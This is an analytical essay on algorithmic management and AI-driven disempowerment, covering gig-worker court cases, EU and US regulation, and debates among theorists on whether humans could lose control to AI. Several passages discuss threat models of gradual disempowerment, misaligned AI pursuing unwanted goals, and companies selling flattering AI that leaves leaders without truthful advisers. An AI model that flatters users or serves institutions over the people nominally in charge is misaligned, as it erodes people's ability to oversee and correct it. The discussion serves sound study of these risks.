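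Amodei's distinction is clear for a cancer drug, which doctors and regulators can test before anyone takes it, but less clear when the task is itself a decision about people. For one employer, ranking job applicants is only a task, but screening software that many employers share can reject the same person for job after job, even if no government has handed over any authority.

Amodei does want to limit some delegation. He argued that people should keep meaningfully supervising AI that builds the next generation of AI, because its abilities could otherwise grow too fast for anyone to control. Anthropic is already close to that limit, since Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

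## How workers, courts, regulators and consumers pushed back, 2015 to 2026

Drivers, couriers and writers had been fighting for years over particular decisions handed to machines by the time AI executives were arguing over how many decisions people should hand over. Some workers changed who makes a decision, such as by winning a rule that a person must approve each dismissal, while others changed only the terms, such as how much a company pays under a formula it still controls.

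### Drivers sue and log off

In June 2015 California's labour commissioner ruled that Barbara Berwick had been an employee of Uber and ordered the company to pay her about $4,000 for expenses. The ruling covered only her. A British case against Uber, brought by James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, had much wider effects. An employment tribunal ruled in 2016 that they were "workers", a category in British law between employees and the self-employed, and the Supreme Court agreed in February 2021.

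Uber then gave its British drivers holiday pay, pensions and at least the minimum wage from the moment they accepted a trip until they dropped off the passenger. It still paid nothing for time spent waiting for a trip. Its software continued to assign jobs, and the drivers' new status didn't stop Uber from replacing its fixed fare formula with dynamic pricing two years later.

A 2019 California law made it harder for companies to treat workers as contractors. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other platforms spent about $200 million on a ballot measure, Proposition 22, to exempt their drivers, and about 59% of voters approved it in November 2020. Drivers gained guaranteed minimum earnings for time spent on trips but remained contractors.

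Other drivers tried to fool the software. In 2019 drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, told the television station WJLA that they all switched off their apps shortly before planes landed. With no cars available, the software raised the fare, and the drivers then switched their apps back on. The extra money came from passengers, and Uber could stop the trick by changing its code. In 2020 Bloomberg reported that some drivers delivering for Amazon around Chicago had hung phones in trees near its Whole Foods stores so that the software would register them as the nearest drivers. This took deliveries from other drivers and cost Amazon nothing.

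Striking is risky if the software penalises absence. Deliveroo's system in Italy reduced couriers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike. A Bologna court ruled this unlawful in 2020, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

### The Hollywood writers' agreement

American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. One fear was that a studio would have a chatbot write a bad script and then hire a writer to fix it. The studio could call the job a rewrite, which pays less than an original script, and the writer might lose credit for the story.

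The agreement that ended the 2023 Writers Guild of America strike barred studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's pay or credit. This removed most of the benefit of giving writers AI-generated drafts to revise. Studios had to tell writers if any material they handed over came from AI, and they couldn't require writers to use AI. Writers could use it themselves if the studio consented. The two sides left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts.

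Writers gained the right to refuse AI tools. They had leverage that Uber drivers lack, because one union negotiated for almost all of them and the studios couldn't easily make shows without them. That leverage would weaken if studios could get scripts of the same quality from a model.

### Drivers dismissed by software

In April 2021 a court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, ordered the company to reinstate British drivers whom an algorithm had dismissed, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber didn't appear in court to defend itself, so the court didn't test its arguments.

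In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of four drivers, three of them in Britain, whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud without speaking to them first. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but it couldn't show that this was much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors had counted against them and roughly how much weight each had, so they could challenge the decisions. It rejected Uber's argument that these were trade secrets, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports. In three rulings that day against Uber and a rival, Ola, the judges granted most of what the drivers had asked to know, according to Metikoš's *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023).

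Uber responded with more details about the human review that the court had already dismissed. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, a lower court found in October 2023 that Uber had told two of the drivers nothing about the automated part of the decision. The penalties Uber owed them, €4,000 a day, had reached €584,000 and would keep growing until it complied. The judge thought Uber might be withholding information on purpose to protect its business model. Six months after winning on appeal, the two drivers still didn't have their explanation, and the appeal ruling hadn't given them their accounts back.

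In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million because software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings with no human involvement, and had permanently removed some over ratings. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

Uber says it will appeal the Dutch regulator's $966 million fine for automating driver suspensions, and denies that it ever automated permanent removals. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That number leaves out drivers Uber suspended over suspected fraud, and it covers only one year of a case that spans 2018 to 2022. Courts often reduce or cancel fines of this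 size, and none of the money goes to drivers. A Swiss group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

Drivers in the Netherlands have had less success in changing their status. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected the trade union FNV's request to treat all Uber drivers as employees. Some drivers had supported Uber, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers*.

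In a newer Dutch case, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a foundation argues that Uber breaks European data protection law each time its software sets a driver's pay or assigns a ride without human involvement. Uber could hardly employ people to approve every fare, so it might have to redesign how it pays drivers if it lost.

### Warehouse quotas and state laws

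Since January 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing about any quota they must meet. Employers can't enforce a quota that prevents people from taking breaks or using the toilet. New York introduced a similar law in 2023.

In June 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for about 59,000 violations of the state's warehouse quota law at two warehouses, or roughly $100 each. Amazon said it had no quotas because it compared workers with one another. The labour commissioner replied that the law was meant to prevent exactly this kind of hidden target. Amazon appealed. The fine is evidence that the state enforces the law, but not that anyone now works at a safer pace. Even if Amazon complied fully, it could set any target it liked, as long as workers knew about it and could take their breaks.

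In 2025 California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its notification rules would also cover harmless tools. Supporters brought back a version of the bill in 2026. Separately, the state's privacy regulator has adopted rules that, from January 2027, will let people opt out of some fully automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, unless the company offers an appeal to a human.

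Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024. It required companies that make or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to offer people an appeal. In August 2025, lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's by name in the order.

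### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive is the most ambitious attempt to regulate the use of apps to manage workers. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, and the European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as self-employed.

The Commission proposed the law in December 2021. Its draft listed five signs that a platform controls its workers, and any two would have led courts to presume that someone was an employee. After long negotiations, governments kept the presumption but left each country to define control. They adopted the directive in October 2024, with only Germany abstaining, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026).

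Under the presumption, a courier who claims to be an employee no longer has to prove it if the facts suggest that the platform directs the work. Instead, the platform has to prove that the courier is self-employed. This could help people like the Dutch drivers, but someone with several clients and real control over prices may still count as self-employed.

The rules on algorithms cover self-employed people too. They treat different decisions differently:

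| Decision | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Who gets a job | Software may decide, but the platform must disclose the main factors |
| What the job pays | Software may decide, but the platform must disclose the main factors |
| Whether to suspend or remove someone | A person must decide, and the platform must give written reasons by the day it takes effect |

A worker can ask for a review of a decision, and the platform must answer within two weeks. Platforms must not use software to infer workers' emotions or predict whether they will join a union. They must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and give workers a private channel to talk to one another.

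The directive therefore requires a human to decide dismissals, but for pay and job assignment it mostly changes only the conditions under which software decides. A human decision could still be as symbolic as the one in Kraków. To prevent that, the directive requires platforms to give the people who oversee the software the training and authority to overrule it, and protects them from dismissal for doing so. Amazon's warehouse managers, who had trouble overriding their staffing software, have no such protection.

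Platforms objected that most of their workers want to be self-employed, and that hiring them would mean higher prices and less flexible hours. Some workers do seem to want self-employment, judging by the drivers who sided with Uber in Amsterdam. The claim about prices and hours can be tested in Spain, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery company Glovo were employees, and a 2021 law extended the principle to other delivery apps. Deliveroo left the country that year. Glovo did not announce until December 2024 that it would employ its couriers, and Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million from it in unpaid contributions and fines.

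Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three that had adopted the necessary laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Stawiska (2026) put the final number at four in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The fourth was apparently Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*.

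Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that hadn't published a draft. France was still writing one, although a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux had found that they earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late in putting a directive into national law, but only after a long process. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million, about 40 cents per resident, for its delay in passing a law to protect whistleblowers. A government that dislikes the directive might decide the delay is worth the fine.

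### Rules for ordinary employees

The directive doesn't protect an Amazon warehouse employee or a call-centre worker whose software scores every call. The EU AI Act covers some of these people because it treats AI for hiring and managing workers as high-risk, as it does AI for credit scoring. Companies that sell such systems must assess risks and check the data the systems use. Employers have fewer duties, mainly to tell workers before using a system and to ensure that a person oversees it (Pape, 2026, *Towards a quality jobs act*). These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027.

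In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out that simpler software may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, and that a system can obey privacy law while setting unreasonable targets. They cite an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies already used AI or algorithmic management.

The Commission has promised to fill these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act. Its plans cover algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, retraining and enforcement (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). Trade unions want the act to keep a "human in control" of management software. BusinessEurope, which represents employers, warns that too much regulation could harm competitiveness and says job quality in Europe is already good. On 1 December 2026, with the proposal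 still unpublished, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters, according to EFBWW, a federation of construction unions. Even a strong proposal would need approval from governments and the European Parliament, and would probably take years to reach workplaces.

Aloisi and De Stefano want workers to bargain over new systems, because an employer can consult them shortly before installing one and then ignore what they say. They cite an OECD experiment at three German firms in which consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to settle the question, but the result is some evidence against the idea that giving workers a say must reduce efficiency.

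### Opt-outs and votes

Consumers can refuse some automated decisions, but few do if they have to find the setting themselves. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) found in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* that people who had opted out of targeted adverts through the American advertising industry's scheme accounted for 0.23% of advert impressions. The Digital Services Act's right to a feed without profiling also depends on users finding the setting.

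Many people refuse to be tracked when refusing is easy. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and most American users refused. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Users' preferences hadn't changed, but now they only had to tap "no". Apple, which also sells advertising, made the decision to give them that option.

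In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. The question was about pace, so the answers can't show which decisions people would take back from machines.

The next month Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, talking about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that many voters blamed on data centres. An analysis by Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, found that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly while groups in favour of AI safety did well. Strong federal laws are now more likely, but they would still need President Trump's signature.

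### Which kinds of resistance worked

Sorted by result, the cases from credit scoring onwards look like this:

| Result | Examples | Did it change who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | The Dutch tax authority's risk model; SafeRent's scores for voucher holders | Yes |
| Softened | British drivers' minimum wage; California's quota law; the SCHUFA ruling on explanations | Mostly no |
| Delayed | The EU AI Act's duties for hiring and credit; Colorado's law; the Platform Work Directive in most countries | Not yet |
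| Ignored | The Amsterdam order to explain dismissals, at least for its first six months; much of New York City's audit law | No |

The writers' agreement doesn't fit the table well because it stopped a practice that had not yet become common. Leonia's street closures worked until a court overturned them.

As with credit and tenant scores, collective or public action achieved much more than individual opt-outs and tricks with the app. It was also easy to check whether the successful demands had been met. Anyone can see whether SafeRent still gives landlords a score for a voucher holder, and a writer knows whether a studio has made them use a chatbot. It is much harder to establish whether a reviewer in Kraków really considered a driver's case, and the drivers needed an appeal court to establish that.

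## The argument over who gains the power, 2016 to 2026

The drivers who won in Amsterdam knew whom to sue, because Uber owned the software, chose its purpose and could have switched it off. Writers on power and algorithms disagree about whether software will always have an owner with such control. Some think software mainly strengthens the companies and governments that use it, while others think those companies and governments could lose control too.

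### Decisions that people can't follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher is concerned with the legitimacy of public decisions, not with machines seizing power. He uses "algocracy" to mean government organised around algorithms, which limit how far people can take part in decisions. Officials adopt the software because it is fast and accurate, but the public may be unable to influence or understand the resulting decisions. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can do both, so a government could lose some of its right to make decisions even as those decisions improve.

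Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is free shelf space, so very different products sit side by side. The workers know this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. He thought the same could happen in tax enforcement or the courts.

One objection is that people write the software, so the power is theirs. Danaher replies that machine learning systems find their own rules, and programmers build new programs on top of old ones, until even experts can't follow the result. If a few experts could follow it, everyone else would have to trust them, which he also considers a threat to legitimacy.

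He doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms, which may catch more tax evaders and show less bias than officials do. But he doubts the usual remedies. A human reviewer can't check reasoning that no human understands. A personal AI adviser might not help either. In chess teams that paired people with computers at the time, top players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often. A citizen might likewise do best by obeying the adviser.

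The Dutch benefits scandal partly fits this account, because officials investigated families without knowing why the model had picked them. But most of the harm came from the all-or-nothing repayment rule, and parents who understood that rule could still have lost their homes.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues, in reply to Danaher, that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads a government to violate the public's rights or its own duties to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties, so the standards for human rulers apply to them with less force. This makes rule by a machine harder to condemn in theory, but the point matters less for today's software, because a tax office has those duties whatever tools it uses.

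The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that people can remain dependent on experts even if an explanation tells them how different data would have changed their result. She wants the public to know how a whole system distributes benefits and burdens. Blattner and Nelson's comparison of credit records provides this kind of information, which no borrower could have got by asking about their own loan.

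### Power for the owners

Zuboff (2019) argues in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* that the owners' economic aims direct the technology: "The economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet." Google at first used records of people's searches only to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, and the company began using the records to predict which adverts people would click. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

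According to Zuboff, competition then pushed companies to collect more data from more parts of life, and eventually to shape behaviour, because that is the surest way to predict it. Her example is shutting down a car's engine when the driver is late with an insurance payment.

Zuboff also argues that these companies no longer rely on people as consumers. Earlier companies needed the public as workers and customers, which gave people some leverage. Now users supply the data, and the customers are other businesses. She anticipates Kulveit and colleagues' idea of implicit influence but overstates her case, because advertisers still need people who can buy things. Companies' control over behaviour also looks weaker than she suggests. The feed experiments mostly found small effects, and advertisers' own software wasted money on pages made only to carry adverts.

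In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), Morozov objected that Zuboff emphasises surveillance at the expense of capitalism. The Buy Box dispute shows why this matters. If the FTC is right, Amazon can keep prices high on other websites by watching what sellers charge there, without spying on any shopper, so a ban on collecting personal data would leave that power intact.

Zuboff thinks democracies can still regulate or even outlaw surveillance capitalism. She later wrote that it is what happened when American democracy "stood down" (*Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022)). Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, is unimpressed by the privacy laws passed so far in Europe and California. He writes that organisations had to tweak their newsletter sign-ups while the big data companies carried on.

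In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw on a thousand years of history to argue that new technology makes most people richer only if it creates useful work for them and they have enough bargaining power to claim a share. For example, British workers' wages hardly rose for decades during the Industrial Revolution, although factories were producing far more.

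Their argument depends on the difference between what the average worker produces and what one more worker would add. Suppose 100 people in a warehouse ship 10,000 parcels a day, and hiring one more would add 80. After the company installs robots, 40 people ship 12,000. Output per worker has tripled, from 100 parcels to 300. But if one more worker would now add only 20, the company has less reason to hire anyone or raise pay.

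Acemoglu and Johnson want governments and unions to steer technology towards tools that make workers more useful. But nobody can reliably tell in advance which tools will do that. The Hollywood writers avoided this problem by bargaining over how studios could use AI, whatever its capabilities turned out to be.

### Power that needs a justification

Even if the owners clearly have the power, they may not be entitled to it. In work published since 2022, the philosopher Seth Lazar asks what a power is for, how its holder uses it, and whether that holder is the right one to have it. A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. For example, Uber could pay drivers generously under a formula they can't see and didn't help choose. The pay might be fair, but drivers could still object to how Uber set it and to Uber deciding alone.

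Critics often call automated decisions illegitimate, but *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that they have largely ignored what political philosophers have written about legitimacy.

One philosophical tradition holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if the other person never uses it. *Freedom under algorithms* (Donoghue, 2025) mentions this idea but develops a different one, that people are free only if they can reasonably foresee what their choices will lead to. Donoghue's example is a woman who always orders the healthiest dish in a restaurant and always gets a random one. She can order whatever she likes, but her choice doesn't help her eat well.

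Donoghue thinks algorithmic managers put workers in a similar position. A courier on a first shift for Amazon Flex, Amazon's delivery app, returned about a dozen parcels late in the evening instead of ringing people's doorbells. An apparently automated email told the courier to try to deliver every parcel. The courier asked for leniency as a beginner and got much the same answer. Donoghue argues that a human manager would at least have understood the reason, and that workers can usually guess how a human manager will react.

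Human managers can also be unfair and erratic, but Donoghue argues that workers learn their boss's moods and can wait for a better day to ask for time off. He also doubts that explanations from software would help much, because they usually come after a decision, and the system may have changed before the next one.

He goes too far in calling this unpredictability unavoidable. With data from thousands of Uber trips, Binns and colleagues could predict most of the variation in drivers' pay. Much of the uncertainty therefore came from what Uber chose not to tell drivers, and Uber could tell them more without giving up the software.

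### Could the owners lose power too?

All these writers can name people who gain power, or at least people who could be held responsible. Kulveit and colleagues think all humans could lose power. They acknowledge the usual concern that AI will concentrate power among a few people, but argue that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that this is unlikely unless AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users don't want. If machines do all the work, wages disappear, but people still own the machines, receive the income, and can tax whatever AI systems earn. The people who run governments and leading AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and they would have few enough rivals to reach a deal.

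A hypothetical example shows how much anyone making this argument concedes. Suppose 100 people each earn $60 in wages, and ten of them also receive $400 each from investments, for a total income of $10,000. Machines then take over all the work and double the total to $20,000, all of which goes to the ten investors.

| Income per person | Before | After, with no tax | After, with a 50% tax shared equally |
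|---|---|---|---|
| The ten investors | $460 | $2,000 | $1,100 |
| The other 90 people | $60 | $0 | $100 |

Humans receive all the income in every column. With the tax, even the 90 are richer than before, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their work. Davidson acknowledges this danger, but he guesses that scenarios in which aligned AI leaves every human without power are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

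Kulveit and a co-author replied in the comments on Davidson's post, arguing that people can keep formal power while losing real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how it is spent. An AI system that works for a government might likewise serve the institution instead of the person nominally in charge. They also argued that owning shares protects people only while the state enforces their property rights, and that wealth does not guarantee independence of mind. As an example, they claimed that anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money influence what Elon Musk thinks.

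Another commenter objected that the way kings lost power was closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual loss. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused.

In his original post, Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, companies sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and eventually even leaders have no adviser who will tell them the truth. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations favourably after adopting false beliefs, which makes the first step plausible but provides little evidence about the rest.

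Davidson also thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. His disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is therefore mostly about what happens to the last few people in charge. Both sides think most people could lose influence if nobody needs their work.

### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain staff. They expect AI to spread only as fast as organisations can change, even if its abilities improve much faster. They reject the view of AI as a potential rival to humans for power, and argue that a system's danger depends on how much power people give it. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

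Some evidence supports them. AI had become far more capable by late 2026, yet only 16% of American employees used it daily. People can also keep control without watching every decision. The five-second trading halt during the Flash Crash worked because people had written the rule beforehand.

But adoption can be quick where a company rebuilds its work around AI, as Anthropic has done. Competition can also weaken controls. Amazon's planners, for example, treated managers who overrode the company's staffing software as a problem to eliminate. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI out-persuades experts, including at getting people to give to charity. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so the finding doesn't refute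 the prediction, but it makes the prediction look less likely to hold.

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a normal technology, but they still worry about inequality and concentrated power. So on who gains, they are closer to Acemoglu and Johnson than to people who see no problem.

### Who controls the systems in use today

These arguments often confuse three situations. In the first, someone holds power over a system, meaning they can decide what it is for and can change or end it. In the second, software carries out that power by applying the holder's decision to particular people. In the third, many separate decisions add up to a result that nobody chose and no single participant can prevent.

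No case since 1989 clearly involves software that holds power itself. The others divide like this:

| Case | Situation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and tenant scores | Carries out someone's power | Companies set the formula and the cut-off |
| Dutch benefits model | Carries out someone's power | The tax authority could withdraw it |
| High-speed trading | Nobody controls the result | Each firm has to match its rivals |
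| Automated advertising | Carries out someone's power | Advertisers set budgets and can block sites |
| Search rankings and the Buy Box | Carries out someone's power | Google and Amazon write the rules |
| Recommender feeds | Carries out someone's power | The platform chooses the weights |
| Ride-hailing and warehouse software | Carries out someone's power | The company sets pay rules and targets |
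| Navigation apps | Nobody controls the result | Traffic depends on thousands of route choices |
| Shared hiring software | Nobody controls the result | No employer decided to shut a person out everywhere |
| Chatbots and AI agents | Carries out someone's power | Users set tasks and developers train the model |

The strike on Minab is missing because the Pentagon hasn't published what the human reviewers saw or whether they could have refused.

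In some cases, a company shapes an outcome without fully deciding it. A navigation company decides that its app will look for the fastest route, but not how much traffic a village gets. Pymetrics built the models that rejected some people from all ten jobs, though each employer was only filling its own vacancies.

### Signs that an owner has lost control

The table supports the view that power has so far moved mainly from some people to others. Evidence against this view would be a case in which an owner wanted to change a system's objective, switch it off, or understand what it had done, but couldn't.

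Owners have often changed objectives, even when they lost something by it. YouTube accepted a fall in views when it replaced clicks with watch time. Trading firms come closest to being unable to change, because no firm can leave the speed race on its own, but an exchange can change the rules for all of them.

People can usually switch these systems off too. Amazon abandoned its hiring tool, and the Dutch tax authority abandoned its risk model. Trading is again the hardest case. During the Flash Crash, each firm could safely switch off its own software, but buyers became scarce when many firms did so at once.

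Owners have most often lacked an understanding of what their systems do. Amazon couldn't be sure that its hiring models had stopped using stand-ins for gender. The owner of a trading program like those in Dou and colleagues' simulated market might see the extra profits and never learn where they came from. Anthropic's employees can't easily read everything their agents produce, and businesses that didn't build the agents are unlikely to find it easier.

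None of these owners had lost all three abilities. Amazon didn't fully understand its hiring models but could still scrap them, and Anthropic's employees can stop an agent whose work they haven't read.

Some people can still lose influence without others gaining it. When drivers filled the lanes of Ellbögen, residents lost control of their streets, but neither the drivers nor the navigation companies gained control of them. A person rejected by ten employers has lost a great deal, but none of the ten gained any say over the other nine. People in this position have no one to bargain with who could fix the whole problem, unless a government or an exchange sets rules for everyone involved.

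## What today's cases can and cannot show about the future

A job seeker turned down by ten employers and a village full of holiday traffic both suffer harm, but neither harm threatens humanity. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that many lesser harms from AI could add up to an existential catastrophe. She contrasts "decisive" risk, where one superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with "accumulative" risk, where smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes its permanent collapse.

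Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack on power grids causes blackouts across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.

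Whether small harms add up like this depends on how much further damage each one causes. Suppose $100 million of damage leads to another $50 million, then another $25 million, and so on, so that the total approaches $200 million. If each round instead causes 90% as much damage as the last, the total approaches $1 billion. At 100% or more, the total keeps growing until something stops it. The Flash Crash was a loop of this kind, and a short pause in trading helped break it.

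A long list of harms doesn't reveal that percentage. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to build and test models of these feedback loops, and don't know which early warnings would show that a society was close to collapse. Critics might object that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the world recovered from the worst of COVID-19, so the pandemic is better evidence that crises can spread than that they can become permanent.

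Her scenario also differs from gradual disempowerment. She describes institutions that break down, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that keep running smoothly but no longer serve people. A blackout would be a warning of breakdown, but it would give little evidence about whether working institutions still serve people.

### Present harms and missing evidence

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from present-day harms. He classes lost jobs, bias and concentrated power as already observable risks, and superintelligence with harmful goals as speculation. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine able to improve itself could set off an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi argues that 60 years without one should make people more sceptical of near-term catastrophe, and that governments should deal with the harms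 they can see.

El Louadi's argument is a response to two 2025 publications about superintelligence, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, lost jobs and concentrated power could be early steps towards the catastrophe, so finding them today is no reason to doubt that it could happen. The line between observation and speculation is also less clear than it looks, since El Louadi supports his entry on lost jobs with a forecast, "300M+ jobs at risk".

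Some of El Louadi's evidence about AI progress is weak too. He notes that annual gains on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%. He also wrote that people had designed every major advance in how the models work. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. AI does much of the work of building AI, although this isn't an intelligence explosion. El Louadi accepted that progress might speed up later.

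He also thinks that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found this claim largely unsupported. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but anyone can check the California example.

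### Ways to read too much into the record

El Louadi's argument can fail without today's cases being good evidence for disempowerment. Several common errors make them look stronger than they are.

People can use AI without losing power. High-frequency traders take part in a large share of trades, but investors such as pension funds still choose which companies to own. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of people who have AI write all their code, who may simply be getting more done. According to *Who's in Charge*, even deferring to someone else needn't be a loss, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to give up authority.

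Writers can also easily pick cases that fit their argument. Describing the Dutch benefits model and Amazon's hiring tool without mentioning that both organisations abandoned them makes delegation look irreversible. Selection can also make delegation look easier to reverse than it is, because court rulings and news reports document reversals but not harms that nobody notices.

Some cases, such as Albania's AI "minister", Diella, only look like machine rule. The screening software that many employers share comes much closer to the feared mechanism of structural disempowerment, because competition encourages each employer to use it.

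Harm to some people may also benefit others. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, its British drivers earned less per hour while the company kept more, so the case fits a transfer of power between people at least as well as a loss of power by humanity as a whole.

Critics often compare software with an ideal decision-maker instead of the person it replaced. Résumé software that ranks applicants higher for having certain names is unfair, but so are many recruiters, and automated screening has sometimes discriminated less than they did.

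Many of the figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Cloudflare, which sells tools for controlling bots, publicised the higher of its two estimates of bot traffic. Companies can also choose figures that make a problem look smaller, as Uber did when it said its average share of fares was stable.

### Why calm so far proves little

People haven't lost control yet, but that doesn't show they are safe. Kulveit and colleagues expect the danger to come from AI that can replace people at almost everything. Calculators replaced people at arithmetic, but people still had to decide what to calculate. Most of the software in the cases since 1989 was similarly narrow. A credit score can replace a loan officer's judgement, but the bank's customers still need jobs to repay their loans.

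The early stages of disempowerment could even look encouraging. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do all of them. An economist who studied only the first part would see workers getting richer. Similarly, labour's steady share of the American economy over the past century is weak evidence of what would happen if employers no longer needed most workers.

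If this defence meant that no observation before full automation could count against the thesis, nobody could test the thesis until it was too late. The defence also gets weaker as AI improves. It was strong when software could only score loans or pick routes, but language models now do many kinds of work. If they replace people across whole industries and those people keep their influence, that would be evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

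### How much should a case change anyone's mind?

Under Bayes' rule, how much a piece of evidence should change our belief in a thesis depends on how likely the evidence would be if the thesis were true, compared with if it were false.

Suppose someone initially gives the disempowerment thesis a 10% chance of being true (an invented figure). Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the thesis would then be true in 100 and false in 900.

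| | Evidence likely either way | Evidence much likelier if the thesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis true, evidence appears | 90 worlds (90% of 100) | 60 worlds (60% of 100) |
| Thesis false, evidence appears | 720 worlds (80% of 900) | 180 worlds (20% of 900) |
| Chance the thesis is true, given the evidence | 90 ÷ 810 = 11% | 60 ÷ 240 = 25% |

Most of today's cases are weak evidence about whether humanity is on course to lose its influence. Companies use more AI, pay workers under secret formulas and resist regulation because doing so makes money, and they would probably do this either way.

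Evidence for the last column would be harder to explain any other way. For example, the owners of a harmful system might try to change it or switch it off and fail. A government that had come to depend on taxes from AI companies might stop responding to voters. Or each round of corrections might take longer than the last, even as courts and regulators gained experience. None of today's cases clearly shows any of these, though the speed race in trading comes close to the first.

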